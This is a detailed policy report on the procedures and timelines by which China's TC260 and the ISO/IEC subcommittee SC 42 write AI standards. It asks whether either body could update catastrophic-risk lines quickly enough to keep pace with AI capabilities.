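# How fast China's TC260 and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 write AI standards, and whether either can keep catastrophic-risk lines current

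## The two standards bodies and the documents they issue

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) and the international subcommittee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), write technical standards for AI. On 11 October 2023, TC260 posted a public draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), for services that generate text, images and other content. It issued the final *Basic Safety Requirements* (2024) 141 days later, on 29 February 2024. SC 42 circulated a proposal for a related document, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), on 29 October 2024, and planned to publish the final text in January 2027. By 8 May 2026, eighteen months after the proposal, the project had reached a vote on a committee draft, according to ISO/IEC's project record for the *Guidance*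 (2026).

The two intervals start at different stages. TC260 already had a full draft in October 2023, while SC 42 was still asking its members whether to begin. The difference in pace is still large enough to matter for any rule about systems whose abilities change within months.

### What a technical standard is for

A technical standard is an agreed specification, guideline or norm that lets different firms build, test or describe a thing in the same way. Most standards are voluntary when they first appear. But a government can make compliance compulsory by writing a standard into law or regulation (Zhu 2024, *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs).

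Regulators rely on standards because laws tend to include little detail on methods. Article 17 of China's 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, requires a security assessment. The *Basic Safety Requirements* supply the content of that assessment by setting requirements for the training data, the model and the provider's security measures. A regulator can also change a standard without amending the law above it, which is a large part of the appeal when technology changes quickly. The drawback is that whoever drafts the standard decides much of what the law means in practice.

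### TC260 and the agencies around it

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which has overall charge of national standards, established TC260. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the date as 15 April 2002 in its database entry *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260)*, which uses the committee's older name. SAC sits under the State Administration for Market Regulation, but TC260's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Zhu describes the actual work on AI standards in China as very much centred on CESI.

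Policy direction comes from a third agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and much of AI. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists Wang Jingtao as both deputy director of the CAC and chairman of TC260. (SESEC is a project funded by the European Commission, the EFTA secretariat and the European standards organisations to follow standardisation in China.) A CAC vice minister had earlier presided over the first meeting of TC260's second committee, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*. A senior official of an agency that issued the generative AI rules therefore also chairs the committee that fills in their technical detail, so the CAC does not have to persuade an outside body to write a document when it wants one soon.

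Zhu found that only research institutes and private enterprises, not officials, drafted China's national AI standards, and calls the arrangement "state-guided but enterprise-led". The newest part of TC260, Working Group 9 on AI security, fits that description. The committee set it up during its meeting week of 31 March to 3 April 2026, and the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory chairs it. SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) counts 89 member organisations in the group, among them the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. By that week TC260 had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security, and was preparing over 80 more.

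### SC 42 and its members

SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). JTC 1 resolved to create it in 2017, and it first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat. The chair, Wael Diab, is also from the United States and holds the post until the end of 2027.

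Experts from companies, universities and public bodies write SC 42's drafts in working groups, but each participating country's national standards body casts a single vote on them (SAC for China, ANSI for the United States). ISO lists dozens of organisations and committees in liaison with SC 42, including the European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International. They have access to its documents but no vote. No regulator backs SC 42 as the CAC backs TC260, and nobody can order it to finish by a given date.

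Two other committees have names that are easily confused with these. SAC/TC28/SC42 is the Chinese committee that mirrors the international SC 42, and CESI also runs its secretariat. ISO has its own TC 260, which deals with human resource management.

### What each body issues, and how far it binds

| Body | Document | Who approves it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC | Binding in law |
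| TC260 | Recommended national standard (GB/T) | State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC | Voluntary in law; close to binding where a regulator attaches a duty to it |
| TC260 | Guiding technical document (GB/Z) | State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC | Guidance, often for a field still in flux; may later become a GB/T or a GB |
| TC260 | Technical document, such as TC260-003 | TC260 itself | No legal force of its own; authorities may judge services by it |
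| TC260 | Practice guide | TC260, through its secretariat | No legal force of its own; can serve as the basis for official testing |
| SC 42 | International Standard | Participating members of SC 42, then the national bodies of ISO and IEC | Voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract requires it |
| SC 42 | Technical specification (TS) | Participating members of SC 42, with fewer ballots | Voluntary, as above |
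| SC 42 | Technical report (TR) | Participating members of SC 42 | Information only; contains no requirements |

ISO's forms list one more document type, the Publicly Available Specification, which a committee can begin without a formal ballot on the proposal. SC 42 can also amend its published standards. In June 2026, its work list at ISO included an amendment to add generative AI to its 2022 standard on AI terminology.

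TC260 often issues a practice guide or technical document first and develops a national standard from it later. In March 2026 its secretariat published a draft practice guide on home camera security, as the basis for testing under a CAC labelling scheme. Within weeks a TC260 working group was considering a proposal to turn the guide into a national standard. The *Basic Safety Requirements* also began as a technical document, TC260-003. SESEC says TC260 chose this form because the matter was urgent: companies needed to know how to comply with the Interim Measures, and a technical document can skip the open call for drafters that a standards project must hold. TC260 issued a call for drafters of a full standard as soon as the technical document was out. That standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*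 (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, was published on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. Its drafters worked from TC260-003, according to a translator's note in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the English version from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The requirements began as a committee's own guidance and later became a recommended standard, but neither version was binding by itself. They have force because a provider that has to file its algorithm with the authorities under the Interim Measures must first carry out a security assessment. According to SESEC, the provider follows TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements* in this assessment and submits the report to the competent authority. The authority reads the report against the same text, since under its scope clause the oversight department can use it as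 a reference for judging how safe a service is. A company could in principle ignore the recommended text, but it would then have to explain to the regulator why its assessment used different criteria, and few companies waiting to launch a product are likely to try.

CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (December 2025), an overview, says it is unclear to what extent Chinese developers will follow the standards as they rush to release new models. The authorities can check a company when it files, but the filing does not show that the company's later practice matches its report.

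The CAC is now also seeking mandatory standards. At the 2026 meetings, Working Group 9 discussed two projects for them, one on AI services that imitate human companionship and one on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The CAC proposed the agent standard, and China Mobile leads the drafting. Some stakeholders objected that nobody had settled what counts as an agent and that binding rules could hold back an immature technology. The group's leaders expected the companionship standard to be approved in April 2027, a year after the government issued the regulation that the standard supports. TC260 seems to work somewhat more slowly when its standards are legally binding.

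SC 42's texts take effect less directly. A customer or an insurer can ask a company for a certificate showing that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems. SC 42 has also published requirements for the bodies that audit companies against that standard. A government can adopt all or part of an international text. These steps come after publication and vary by country, so a change agreed in SC 42 may reach companies at quite different times.

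### Catastrophic-risk lines and content-safety thresholds

A catastrophic-risk line is a stated capability or behaviour of an AI system, connected to mass harm or loss of human control, that triggers a duty or prohibition when a system reaches it. For example, a hypothetical rule might say that if a model can give a person without specialist training substantial help in making a biological weapon, its developer may not release it until tests show that safeguards block that help. Guidance that lacks the capability, the harm or the consequence may still be useful, but it is not a line. SC 42's 2024 proposal, for instance, mentions that generative AI might ease access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not set a level at which anybody must act.

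Most numerical limits in the Chinese generative AI documents concern the content of training data and outputs. The October 2023 draft listed 31 risks in this content. Zhu gives the main headings of the TC260 text as violations of core socialist values, discrimination, breaches of commercial law, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specific services such as medical information. The draft also defined a "sampling qualified rate", the percentage of sampled items that contain none of the 31 risks. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that providers had to blacklist a training data source if more than 5 percent of its content was illegal or inappropriate. CSET interprets the Chinese standards, taken together, as reflecting the leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

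These are content-safety thresholds, which allow a limited number of bad items in a sample. They age rather slowly, because whether a sentence is illegal depends little on how capable the system that wrote it is. With a catastrophic-risk line, a single failure could be enough to cause mass harm, so a low failure rate is little reassurance. The tests behind such a line also become outdated as systems improve, because questions that once separated dangerous models from harmless ones no longer do so when every new model can answer them. A committee could therefore revise content thresholds quickly and competently and still have shown little about its ability to keep a catastrophic-risk line current.

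Translation blurs the distinction further because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". CSET translates one title as "Basic Safety Requirements", while SESEC and Geopolitechs translate the same title as "Basic Security Requirements". An English reader may take "AI security" to mean protection against hackers and "AI safety" to mean protection against dangerous or uncontrolled systems. The Chinese title doesn't separate the two, so readers can only tell which hazards a document covers from its clauses. A cybersecurity committee can also take up the broader subject while still using the word *anquan*.

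### China's seats in SC 42

The two processes also share people. More than 100 Chinese experts are registered in SC 42, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), which covers a December 2025 meeting of the mirror committee. Chinese experts convene two of SC 42's five working groups, on data and on computational approaches. The data post is a recent gain, since an American still held it in JTC 1's November 2024 list. By the end of 2025, Chinese experts had led work on six published documents: two International Standards, two technical specifications and two technical reports. A convenor steers discussion and can influence which drafts move forward, but China still has one vote at a ballot.

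One of the Chinese-led projects is the generative AI guidance whose slow progress is described at the start of this report. Its proposed project leader works at Alibaba. At the December 2025 meeting, drafters from Alibaba Cloud who contribute to that guidance proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They used the international draft as their framework but expected to change the content substantially to suit Chinese conditions. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted the national version published urgently, before the international one if necessary.

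## How a TC260 document is made, step by step

A Chinese national standard goes through six stages: proposal, project approval, drafting, public comment, technical review, and approval with publication. A transition period usually follows before it takes effect. The rules are in SAMR's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the Administrative Measures for National Standards, which came into force on 1 March 2023. SAMR is the State Administration for Market Regulation, the agency above SAC. (In an unofficial English version, SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards (2022)* (2022), mandatory standards appear as "compulsory" and recommended ones as "voluntary".)

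TC260 must follow the Measures when it works on a mandatory or recommended national standard. The Measures don't cover its own technical documents and practice guides, so it can issue those much sooner.

### The six stages for a recommended standard

Under Article 18, a government department, company, association or private citizen can start the process by suggesting a national standard. Suggestions for recommended standards can go straight to TC260. At this point, a title and a short case for the standard are enough, according to *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (Che, Du and Pang, 2024), a guide to the Measures by staff of the China National Institute of Standardization.

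TC260 then considers whether the subject belongs to its field, whether a standard is feasible, and how it would fit with existing laws and standards. If it wants to go ahead, all its members vote. Any ministry or industry association that supervises the committee reviews the application before it reaches SAC. The application must include a draft of the standard, so drafting starts before the project officially exists.

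SAC decides whether to approve the project. A specialist review body first checks the paperwork and looks for overlap with other standards, and experts then judge its policy fit and technical merit. SAC must post the proposed project online for comment, generally for at least 30 days. If SAC approves the project, it issues a project plan, and TC260 has 18 months to submit a finished text.

A drafting group writes the public draft and an explanatory note covering test results, expected economic effects, comparisons with foreign standards and how serious disagreements were handled. TC260 posts both for comment, generally for at least 60 days, and sends the draft to its members at the same time. The drafters can accept all or part of a comment or reject it, and they must give reasons for a rejection.

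The 2022 Measures require technical review to take place at a meeting, which can be online. Committees used to be able to review a draft by letter, but Che and colleagues explain that members could not discuss their objections properly that way. The vote follows separate rules for technical committees. The three-quarters majority in Article 29, which Che and colleagues describe as the stricter test, applies to the expert panels that review standards in fields without a committee. Che and colleagues also point out that drafters may not serve on an expert panel, but a drafter who sits on a technical committee, such as TC260, takes part in the review and votes.

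After the vote, TC260 sends the final text to SAC, with a table of the comments and the minutes of the meeting. The specialist body checks that TC260 followed the procedure and that the text is consistent with the law and other standards. SAC then approves, numbers and announces the standard.

Article 35 calls for a "reasonable" transition period but doesn't specify its length. According to Che and colleagues, the period is usually six months for a recommended standard, though a few take effect on the day of publication. During this period companies may follow either the old standard or the new one, so a developer could keep using an outdated risk line for half a year after the new one came out.

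### The shortest lawful total

| Step | Who decides | Time limit for a recommended standard | How short it can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | TC260, by a vote of its full membership | None | As fast as the committee can vote |
| Project approval | SAC, after an expert assessment | Public notice, generally at least 30 days | 30 days plus the assessment; less in an emergency |
| Drafting | Drafting group under TC260 | No minimum; at most 18 months from project plan to submission, plus one extension of 6 months | Very short if the draft is already mature |
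| Public comment | TC260 | Generally at least 60 days | 60 days; less in an emergency |
| Technical review | TC260, at a meeting | None | As fast as the committee can meet |
| Approval and publication | SAC | None | As fast as SAC can check the file |
| Transition | SAC, on TC260's suggestion | "Reasonable"; usually 6 months | None at all in a few cases |

Only the project notice and the public comment round have a minimum length, and together they take at least 90 days. If the standard takes effect on publication, the legal minimum is 90 days plus the time the work itself takes. The usual transition period raises that minimum to about nine months.

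Suppose TC260 starts with a finished draft, and the committee vote, SAC's assessment, the revision after comments, the review meeting and the final check take two weeks each. The standard would come out after 160 days, a little over five months, and with the usual transition it would take effect about eleven months after the start. The Measures don't forbid this pace, but it would need a mature draft, few objections and a quick answer from SAC at the start and at the end.

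The longest lawful total is harder to give. TC260 has 24 months, including its one extension, between the project plan and the submission of the final text, but that limit excludes the time before SAC issues the plan and the time SAC spends on the finished file. A standard could meet every deadline in the Measures and still take well over two years from the first suggestion.

### Where the state can shorten a step

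The Measures have no general fast track for technology that changes quickly. Article 33 allows shorter time limits, but only for standards needed urgently because of an emergency. These standards must still go through every stage, including project approval, public comment and a review meeting, although the comment period could presumably be cut from 60 days to a few.

Article 33 doesn't define an emergency, specify who declares one or set a new minimum. A serious accident involving an AI system would seem to qualify. It's less clear that the clause would cover a test result showing that a new model can give dangerous help with biological weapons, because no emergency would have happened yet. A catastrophic-risk line is supposed to work before the harm occurs, so the emergency clause is an awkward way to update one.

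The 30-day and 60-day minimums apply only "generally", which leaves TC260 some further room to set shorter periods, though it does not always do so. One of its draft national standards, on protecting critical information infrastructure, was open for comment for exactly 60 days, from 14 July to 12 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025), a database of digital regulation.

SAC has more freedom over the steps that have no minimum duration. It can quickly assess an application and check a finished file, and it can agree to a short transition. A project that the CAC wants probably benefits more from this discretion than one that a company has suggested.

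The government has also planned some faster channels outside the Measures. The action plan *贯彻实施《国家标准化发展纲要》行动计划（2024—2025年）* (2024), which SAMR issued with 17 other bodies, including the CAC, promises a "green channel" for standards from state research programmes. Proposals for these standards would get a preliminary assessment before the normal project approval. This would help at the beginning of the procedure, but the plan does not exempt the standards from the 60-day comment round. The plan also calls for a mechanism to convert and publish public-safety standards rapidly in an emergency.

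SAMR could change the minimums, since it issued the Measures by its own order. But it would have to change them for national standards in general or write an exception for AI.

### How a mandatory standard differs

Under Article 3, the state should make a standard mandatory when it protects health, life and property, national security or the environment, or when it meets the basic needs of economic and social administration. A line meant to prevent mass harm from AI would easily meet these criteria. To make it bind companies directly, the authorities would have to use the slower of the two national-standard procedures.

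Only a central government department can apply for a project to write a mandatory standard. That department also organises the drafting, comments and technical review, and may ask a technical committee to help. Che and colleagues describe the committee's role as technical advice, not delegated lawmaking. SAC approves the project at the start and usually the finished standard as well, under authority from the State Council. The CAC's proposal for a mandatory standard on AI agents follows this pattern.

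The time limit from project plan to submission is 24 months, with one possible extension of 12 months. China must also notify the World Trade Organization when the draft goes out for comment if, according to Che and colleagues, the standard could significantly affect trade and either departs from international standards or has no international equivalent. This need not add a separate wait, because the notice is part of the comment stage.

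The usual transition period is a year. With the same 90 days of notice and comment, a mandatory standard takes about fifteen months to take effect, not counting the time spent working on it. SAMR's separate measures for mandatory standards take precedence where they set different rules. Once the standard is in force, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails to meet it.

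### The 18-month target

The government's official target is to make national standards in less than 18 months on average. The National Standardization Development Outline of 2021 set this target, and SAMR repeats it for newly approved projects in the 2024–2025 action plan. The average covers every field, including motorcycle helmets and recycled copper, so it is a poor guide to how quickly an urgent AI standard could be ready.

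Che and colleagues link the target to the time limits in the Measures, which run from the project plan to the submission of the final text. They advise committees to do technical comparisons and testing before the application, so that the project can meet its deadline. This may well produce better drafts, but it could also lower the official average without making any standard arrive sooner, because work done before the project plan isn't counted.

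### Changing a standard that is already in force

A full revision begins as a new project and goes through the same stages. The Measures require a review of each standard, generally at least every five years, to decide whether to keep, revise or abolish it. The responsible ministry or committee can hold the review sooner if technology or experience with the standard calls for it, but a committee that did nothing about a risk line for four years would still be within the usual period.

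Committees can use a lighter instrument, the amendment sheet, for small changes. Under Article 44, a committee can propose to adjust, add or delete individual technical requirements. Once SAC approves and announces the sheet, it has the same force as the standard. This would suit a line when only its threshold or test needs updating. A new kind of hazard, or a new duty on developers, would be harder to present as a change to individual technical requirements. The Measures set no minimum comment period for amendment sheets, though separate rules govern how committees handle them.

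### Guiding technical documents, technical documents and practice guides

The Measures also allow a guiding technical document (GB/Z), which is meant for fields that are still changing. In September 2024 the authorities asked for comments on draft rules for these documents, *国家标准化指导性技术文件管理规定（征求意见稿）* (2024). The draft distinguishes documents that give rules or guidance from those that only report data and experience. Documents that give rules or guidance can adopt a technical specification from an international body, which gives SC 42's less formal texts a way into the Chinese system. SAMR's action plan presents the rules as a way to speed up standards for frontier technology, but the procedure must still be open and consider outside views throughout.

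TC260's own technical documents and practice guides go through even fewer steps. Article 32 does not list them among the national standards, so TC260 can issue them without project approval from SAC, a 60-day comment round or SAC's signature at the end. On 21 October 2024 the committee adopted rules for drafting and managing practice guides, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines* (2024).

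The secretariat organises, develops and issues practice guides, according to the preface of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft on the security of AI applications that the secretariat published in January 2026. CESI runs the secretariat, so the institute that coordinates the drafting also gives the final approval. According to the same preface, guides may cover current issues and incidents as well as laws, policies and standards. The secretariat can therefore respond to an event without first arguing that it is an emergency.

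A guide often starts with a regulator's need. The guide on home cameras followed the CAC's draft labelling scheme, and the guide on how well industrial companies protect their data supports the Data Security Law. Companies may well suggest subjects too, but a suggestion becomes a guide only if the secretariat takes it up.

The comment period is much shorter than for a national standard. CADE's *China opens public consultation on draft industrial data security maturity model* (2026) reports that TC260 gave outsiders two weeks, from 4 to 18 January 2026, to respond to the industrial data guide. USITO's *TC260 Released Three Draft Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) reports that it also gave two weeks, from 3 to 17 July, for three guides on erasing data from devices. Two weeks looks like the normal period, but two consultations are too few to show that it is a minimum.

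The three July guides support GB 46864-2025, a mandatory standard, by filling in technical details such as how to erase blocks of storage and how to record the erasure. This puts the duty in a text that is slow to change and some of the method in guides that the secretariat can replace quickly. A catastrophic-risk line could work the same way, with the prohibition in a mandatory standard and the tests in a guide. The secretariat could then update the tests within months, but it could not change the prohibition.

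The shorter route can still be slow. TC260 issued its guide to data security for academic platforms on 16 September 2025, eleven months after comments closed on 14 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for academic and scientific service platforms*. As far as the record shows, no regulator needed that guide for a scheme about to begin. A document's priority seems to affect how long it takes at least as much as the procedure does.

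A regulator can use a practice guide to set requirements without waiting for a national standard. The final labelling rules for connected products, CAC's *网络安全标识管理办法* (2026), let the authorities base each product's requirements on "national standards or technical documents". Manufacturers join the scheme voluntarily. CESI registers the labels, so it has a part in writing the test, issuing it and running the scheme that uses it. This makes coordination easy but gives few people outside CESI a formal chance to stop a bad test.

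### Who takes part in the drafting

Working Group 9 now drafts most of TC260's AI security standards. TC260 announced the group and began recruiting members on 20 March 2026, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). The group held its first meeting within two weeks. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that members discussed a framework for AI security standards, eight proposals for new projects, five standards already in development and two translations. With that much on one agenda, the group can hardly have discussed each text in depth.

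The group's 89 members include the Chinese subsidiaries of Dell and Fujifilm Business Innovation, as well as the foreign companies named earlier. The two agencies that matter most to its work were both at the opening session that week. The agenda published by SESEC (2026) lists addresses by Wang Jingtao, the CAC official who chairs TC260, and Zhu Meina of the SAMR department that manages technical standards. At such a meeting, an official who wants a document soon can settle a lot with an official whose agency approves national standards.

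Only members of TC260's working groups may help draft a standard, according to rules that SESEC (2019) published in English. The organisation leading a project must call for participants within 30 days of taking it on, and then hold a drafting meeting at least every two months. Participants receive the text and the comments on it at least seven days before each meeting and must reply at least three days before the meeting. An organisation loses its place if its delegates miss two meetings in a row, or if it changes them more than three times. These rules are older than the 2022 Measures, and TC260 may have changed the details since.

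They favour organisations that can send the same expert to meeting after meeting, which is easy for a large company but may be hard for a small research group or a foreign specialist. The leading organisation is also barred from publicly contradicting the technical content of the standard. This helps keep a project together, but outsiders may never learn that the lead drafter doubted a threshold.

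Foreign-invested companies can join the drafting on these terms, and SAMR's action plan promises them equal treatment under the law. But a national standard needs a vote at two points, the project application and the technical review. Only members of the full committee can vote at these points, and joining a working group does not give a company a vote.

Practice guides also do not always draw on the full range of companies in the working groups. The January 2026 draft on AI applications lists 22 of its drafting organisations, but not all of them. The 22 include CESI, two state banks, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group, but no foreign company. Zhu found that officials do not draft China's national AI standards, and no ministry is on this list either. However, several of the organisations belong to ministries, and one is the CAC's own data and technology centre. The regulator can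 therefore influence the text from the first draft, while an outside researcher may have only the two-week comment period to raise a problem.

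## How an SC 42 standard is made, ballot by ballot

SC 42 works under Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives. A new edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) came into force on 5 October 2026, replacing both the earlier Directives and the separate supplement for JTC 1 committees (ISO/IEC, 2024). SC 42 started its current projects under the old rules, so their deadlines and ballot lengths change partway through development.

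### From proposal to International Standard

National bodies join SC 42 as participating members, which must vote, or as observers, which may comment. Every national body in ISO and IEC can vote on the last two drafts, even if it has not joined SC 42.

| Stage | Text | Ballot or consultation | What it takes to go on | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and experts from at least five of them (four in small committees) | The proposal fails |
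| Preparatory | Working draft | None | Consensus in the working group | Drafting continues |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for comments; the chair may skip the stage | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it | Another committee draft, or the committee defers or abandons the project |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | A revised DIS, a new committee draft, a technical specification, or cancellation |
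| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | 6 weeks | The same two tests | The committee resubmits a modified draft, publishes a technical specification, or cancels |
| Publication | International Standard | None | Nothing further | |

Abstentions don't count in any of these votes. A vote against a proposal doesn't count if the national body gives no reason, and a vote against a DIS or FDIS doesn't count if it comes without technical comments.

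A company or regulator that wants a new SC 42 standard has to persuade a national body, another committee, an organisation in full liaison, or the leadership of ISO or IEC to propose it. The proposer must supply at least an outline of the draft and nominate a project leader. If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the secretariat can hold an extra four-week ballot to find more.

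Objections from a few members rarely seem to stop a project at this point. In October 2024 the committee agreed to put six proposals to the vote, even though at least one member had objected to each of five of them, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a proposal on the quality of generative AI output. ISO's June 2026 work list includes all six as approved projects.

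The working draft stage has no ballot and no minimum duration. Experts write the draft in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries, and the stage lasts until they agree. A project can probably lose the most time at this stage without anyone missing a vote. In June 2026, four of the six projects from the October 2024 meeting were still at its first step.

From the committee draft onwards, countries comment through their national mirror committees, such as India's LITD 30 (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Overview of LITD 30, Stages of development of standard*). Liaison organisations can comment too, and the committee must treat their comments like those of a national body. But an independent researcher who spots a bad threshold normally has to find a national body or liaison organisation willing to raise it. TC260 lets outsiders comment directly on its public drafts, though sometimes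 for only two weeks.

The secretariat compiles the comments within four weeks of the closing date. It then proposes discussing them at a meeting, circulating a revised committee draft, or moving on to the enquiry stage. The committee must respond to every comment but doesn't have to accept any. A standard can go through any number of committee drafts.

After the enquiry vote, the working group goes through the comments at a meeting. If the DIS passed and needs no technical changes, it goes to publication without a final ballot. If it passed but needs technical changes, the chair can register the revised text as an FDIS or, once only, put it to a second enquiry vote, lasting eight weeks. A DIS that failed can go to an eight-week vote after revision, or back to the committee stage.

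Members can only accept or reject an FDIS. They may comment, but the committee keeps the comments for the next review and makes no technical changes. The central office of ISO or IEC has up to 12 weeks to send the FDIS out, the vote takes six weeks, and publication may take another six. The text of a catastrophic-risk line could therefore be fixed for up to 24 weeks before it is published. If a new model showed an unforeseen dangerous ability during that time, members would have to reject the whole standard or approve it and amend it later.

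### The shortest possible time

The compulsory ballots can take as little as 20 weeks (140 days), with eight weeks for the proposal and 12 for the DIS. This requires the chair to shorten the proposal ballot and skip the committee draft, and the DIS to need no technical changes. A recommended Chinese standard requires at least 90 days of notice and comment. With the default proposal ballot, one committee draft and a final ballot, the SC 42 total is 38 weeks.

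Editing and publication add considerably to this. An ISO target-date planner, made for the old rules, allows about 16 weeks to publish a text directly after the enquiry stage. If there is an FDIS, the planner allows about 20 weeks to prepare it, hold the ballot and publish the standard.

| Step | Fastest route | Route with every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal ballot | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Committee draft | Skipped | 8 weeks |
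| DIS ballot | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Final ballot (if any), editing and publication | 16 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Total | 36 weeks | 52 weeks |

These totals leave out translation, preparing the DIS for circulation, and working through comments. The 2026 clause on the enquiry vote mentions no translation period, but the planner puts one before the ballot. On its 24-month and 36-month schedules, the planner allows a year from the start of the enquiry stage to publication. About 20 to 24 weeks of that year go to preparing and translating the draft and dealing with comments. Adding the proposal ballot and one round on a committee draft brings the total to 72 weeks, or about sixteen and a half months, with hardly any of that time for experts to write the first text.

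A committee could finish ahead of the planner's schedule, because most of the time limits for the secretariat and the central offices are maximums. To do so, it would need a nearly finished draft at the start and very few objections to it.

### Development tracks and the 36-month limit

Until October 2026, ISO offered development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. Each track started when members approved the proposal and ended with publication. On the planner, experts had about a year to prepare the DIS on the 24-month track and about two years on the 36-month track.

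A committee could move a project to a different track after it had started. At its October 2024 plenary, SC 42 moved three projects to 36 months and approved nine-month extensions for two others. The United Kingdom objected to two of these five decisions and Japan to one, but the committee went ahead. A member that wanted a project finished sooner could do little if most others were willing to wait.

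In a circular to its members, ISO (2026) describes the new system as a single, stricter timeline. The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months. It also cancels one that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before that limit, so in practice a DIS must be ready by month 30. The committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months, but only for an International Standard or an amendment to one. Time spent on testing between laboratories doesn't count toward the limit.

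The new limit is nominally looser than the old 18-month and 24-month tracks. It is also slightly looser than the 36-month track, because a project now has to reach only the approval stage by the deadline, not publication. The automatic cancellation is stricter, and a committee can no longer get more time by changing tracks.

The clock also excludes work done before the proposal. SC 42 can register a subject as a preliminary work item and study it for up to 24 months. A project could use all of that time, then a 12-week proposal ballot, the 36 months and the extension, and reach its final ballot after more than six years without missing a deadline.

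### Shorter routes

Four kinds of project need fewer or shorter ballots than a new International Standard. The totals below are minimums and exclude drafting, editing and publication.

| Route | How it starts | Shortest total in ballots | Vote needed to publish | Can it set requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | Proposal ballot, 8 or 12 weeks | 16 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting | Yes |
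| Technical report | Committee decision by simple majority | 8 weeks | Simple majority of participating members voting | No |
| Publicly Available Specification | Committee decision by simple majority; the chair alone for an outside document | 8 weeks | Simple majority of participating members voting | Yes |
| Adoption of an outside text as an International Standard | 4-week ballot with a two-thirds majority | 16 weeks | The two tests for a DIS | Yes |

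A technical specification suits a subject that is still developing. It skips the enquiry stage, and only SC 42's participating members vote on it, in an eight-week ballot. If the text needs technical changes after that ballot, the members must vote again. A committee can also use a technical specification when a full standard gets stuck. The technical management boards of ISO and IEC, which oversee the committees, can instruct a secretariat to submit its latest draft for publication as a technical specification. Such an instruction is the closest ISO/IEC equivalent to an order from the CAC, although the draft would presumably still need the two-thirds vote.

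The Publicly Available Specification is the fastest document that can contain requirements. It is meant for urgent market needs and may not conflict with an existing International Standard. A committee can write one itself or take over a document another organisation has published. If a group of AI developers or a government institute had already published a good test for a dangerous capability, the chair could put it to an eight-week vote without first asking members whether to start the project. But the committee must convert or withdraw the specification after six years at most. None of the unfinished projects on SC 42's June 2026 list is a Publicly Available Specification.

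Until this month, an outside standard could also enter by the fast-track procedure or by JTC 1's own procedure for transposing specifications. A single adoption process has replaced them. An outside organisation first applies for recognition as a submitter. It can then offer a finished document, and if members agree to consider it, the text goes to the usual 12-week enquiry vote. A text that passes is published unless it needs immediate changes, in which case it must go through the ordinary stages or be dropped. This route therefore works best for a document that most countries already accept.

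### Amendments and periodic review

SC 42 can amend a published standard at any time. It does so by a committee decision instead of a proposal ballot, and a simple majority is enough unless the change widens the standard's scope. During an amendment, members may comment only on the part that is changing, so they can't reopen arguments over the rest.

An amendment to an International Standard still needs a 12-week enquiry vote and may also need a committee draft and a final ballot. An amendment to a technical specification may need only one eight-week vote, so a committee that expected to change a risk threshold often would do better to put it in a technical specification. But shorter ballots don't guarantee speed. SC 42's two amendments on generative AI had project editors by October 2024 and had only just completed their enquiry votes by June 2026.

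After two separate amendments to a standard, a third change requires a new edition. Committees can issue corrections more easily, but only to fix errors or ambiguities, not to update outdated information. A new procedure for urgent questions lets a working group clarify a text within four weeks of accepting the request. The clarification can't add or change a requirement, so it could explain how to apply a risk line but not change it.

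The Directives allow a faster route for updating documents that need frequent changes. A committee can ask for a maintenance agency, a small body that looks after the document, and the technical management boards can authorise the agency to update the text or issue amendments. This resembles the Chinese arrangement in which a slow standard sets the duty and a practice guide supplies the technical detail. SC 42 would have to plan for it early, because the boards must decide before the document is published.

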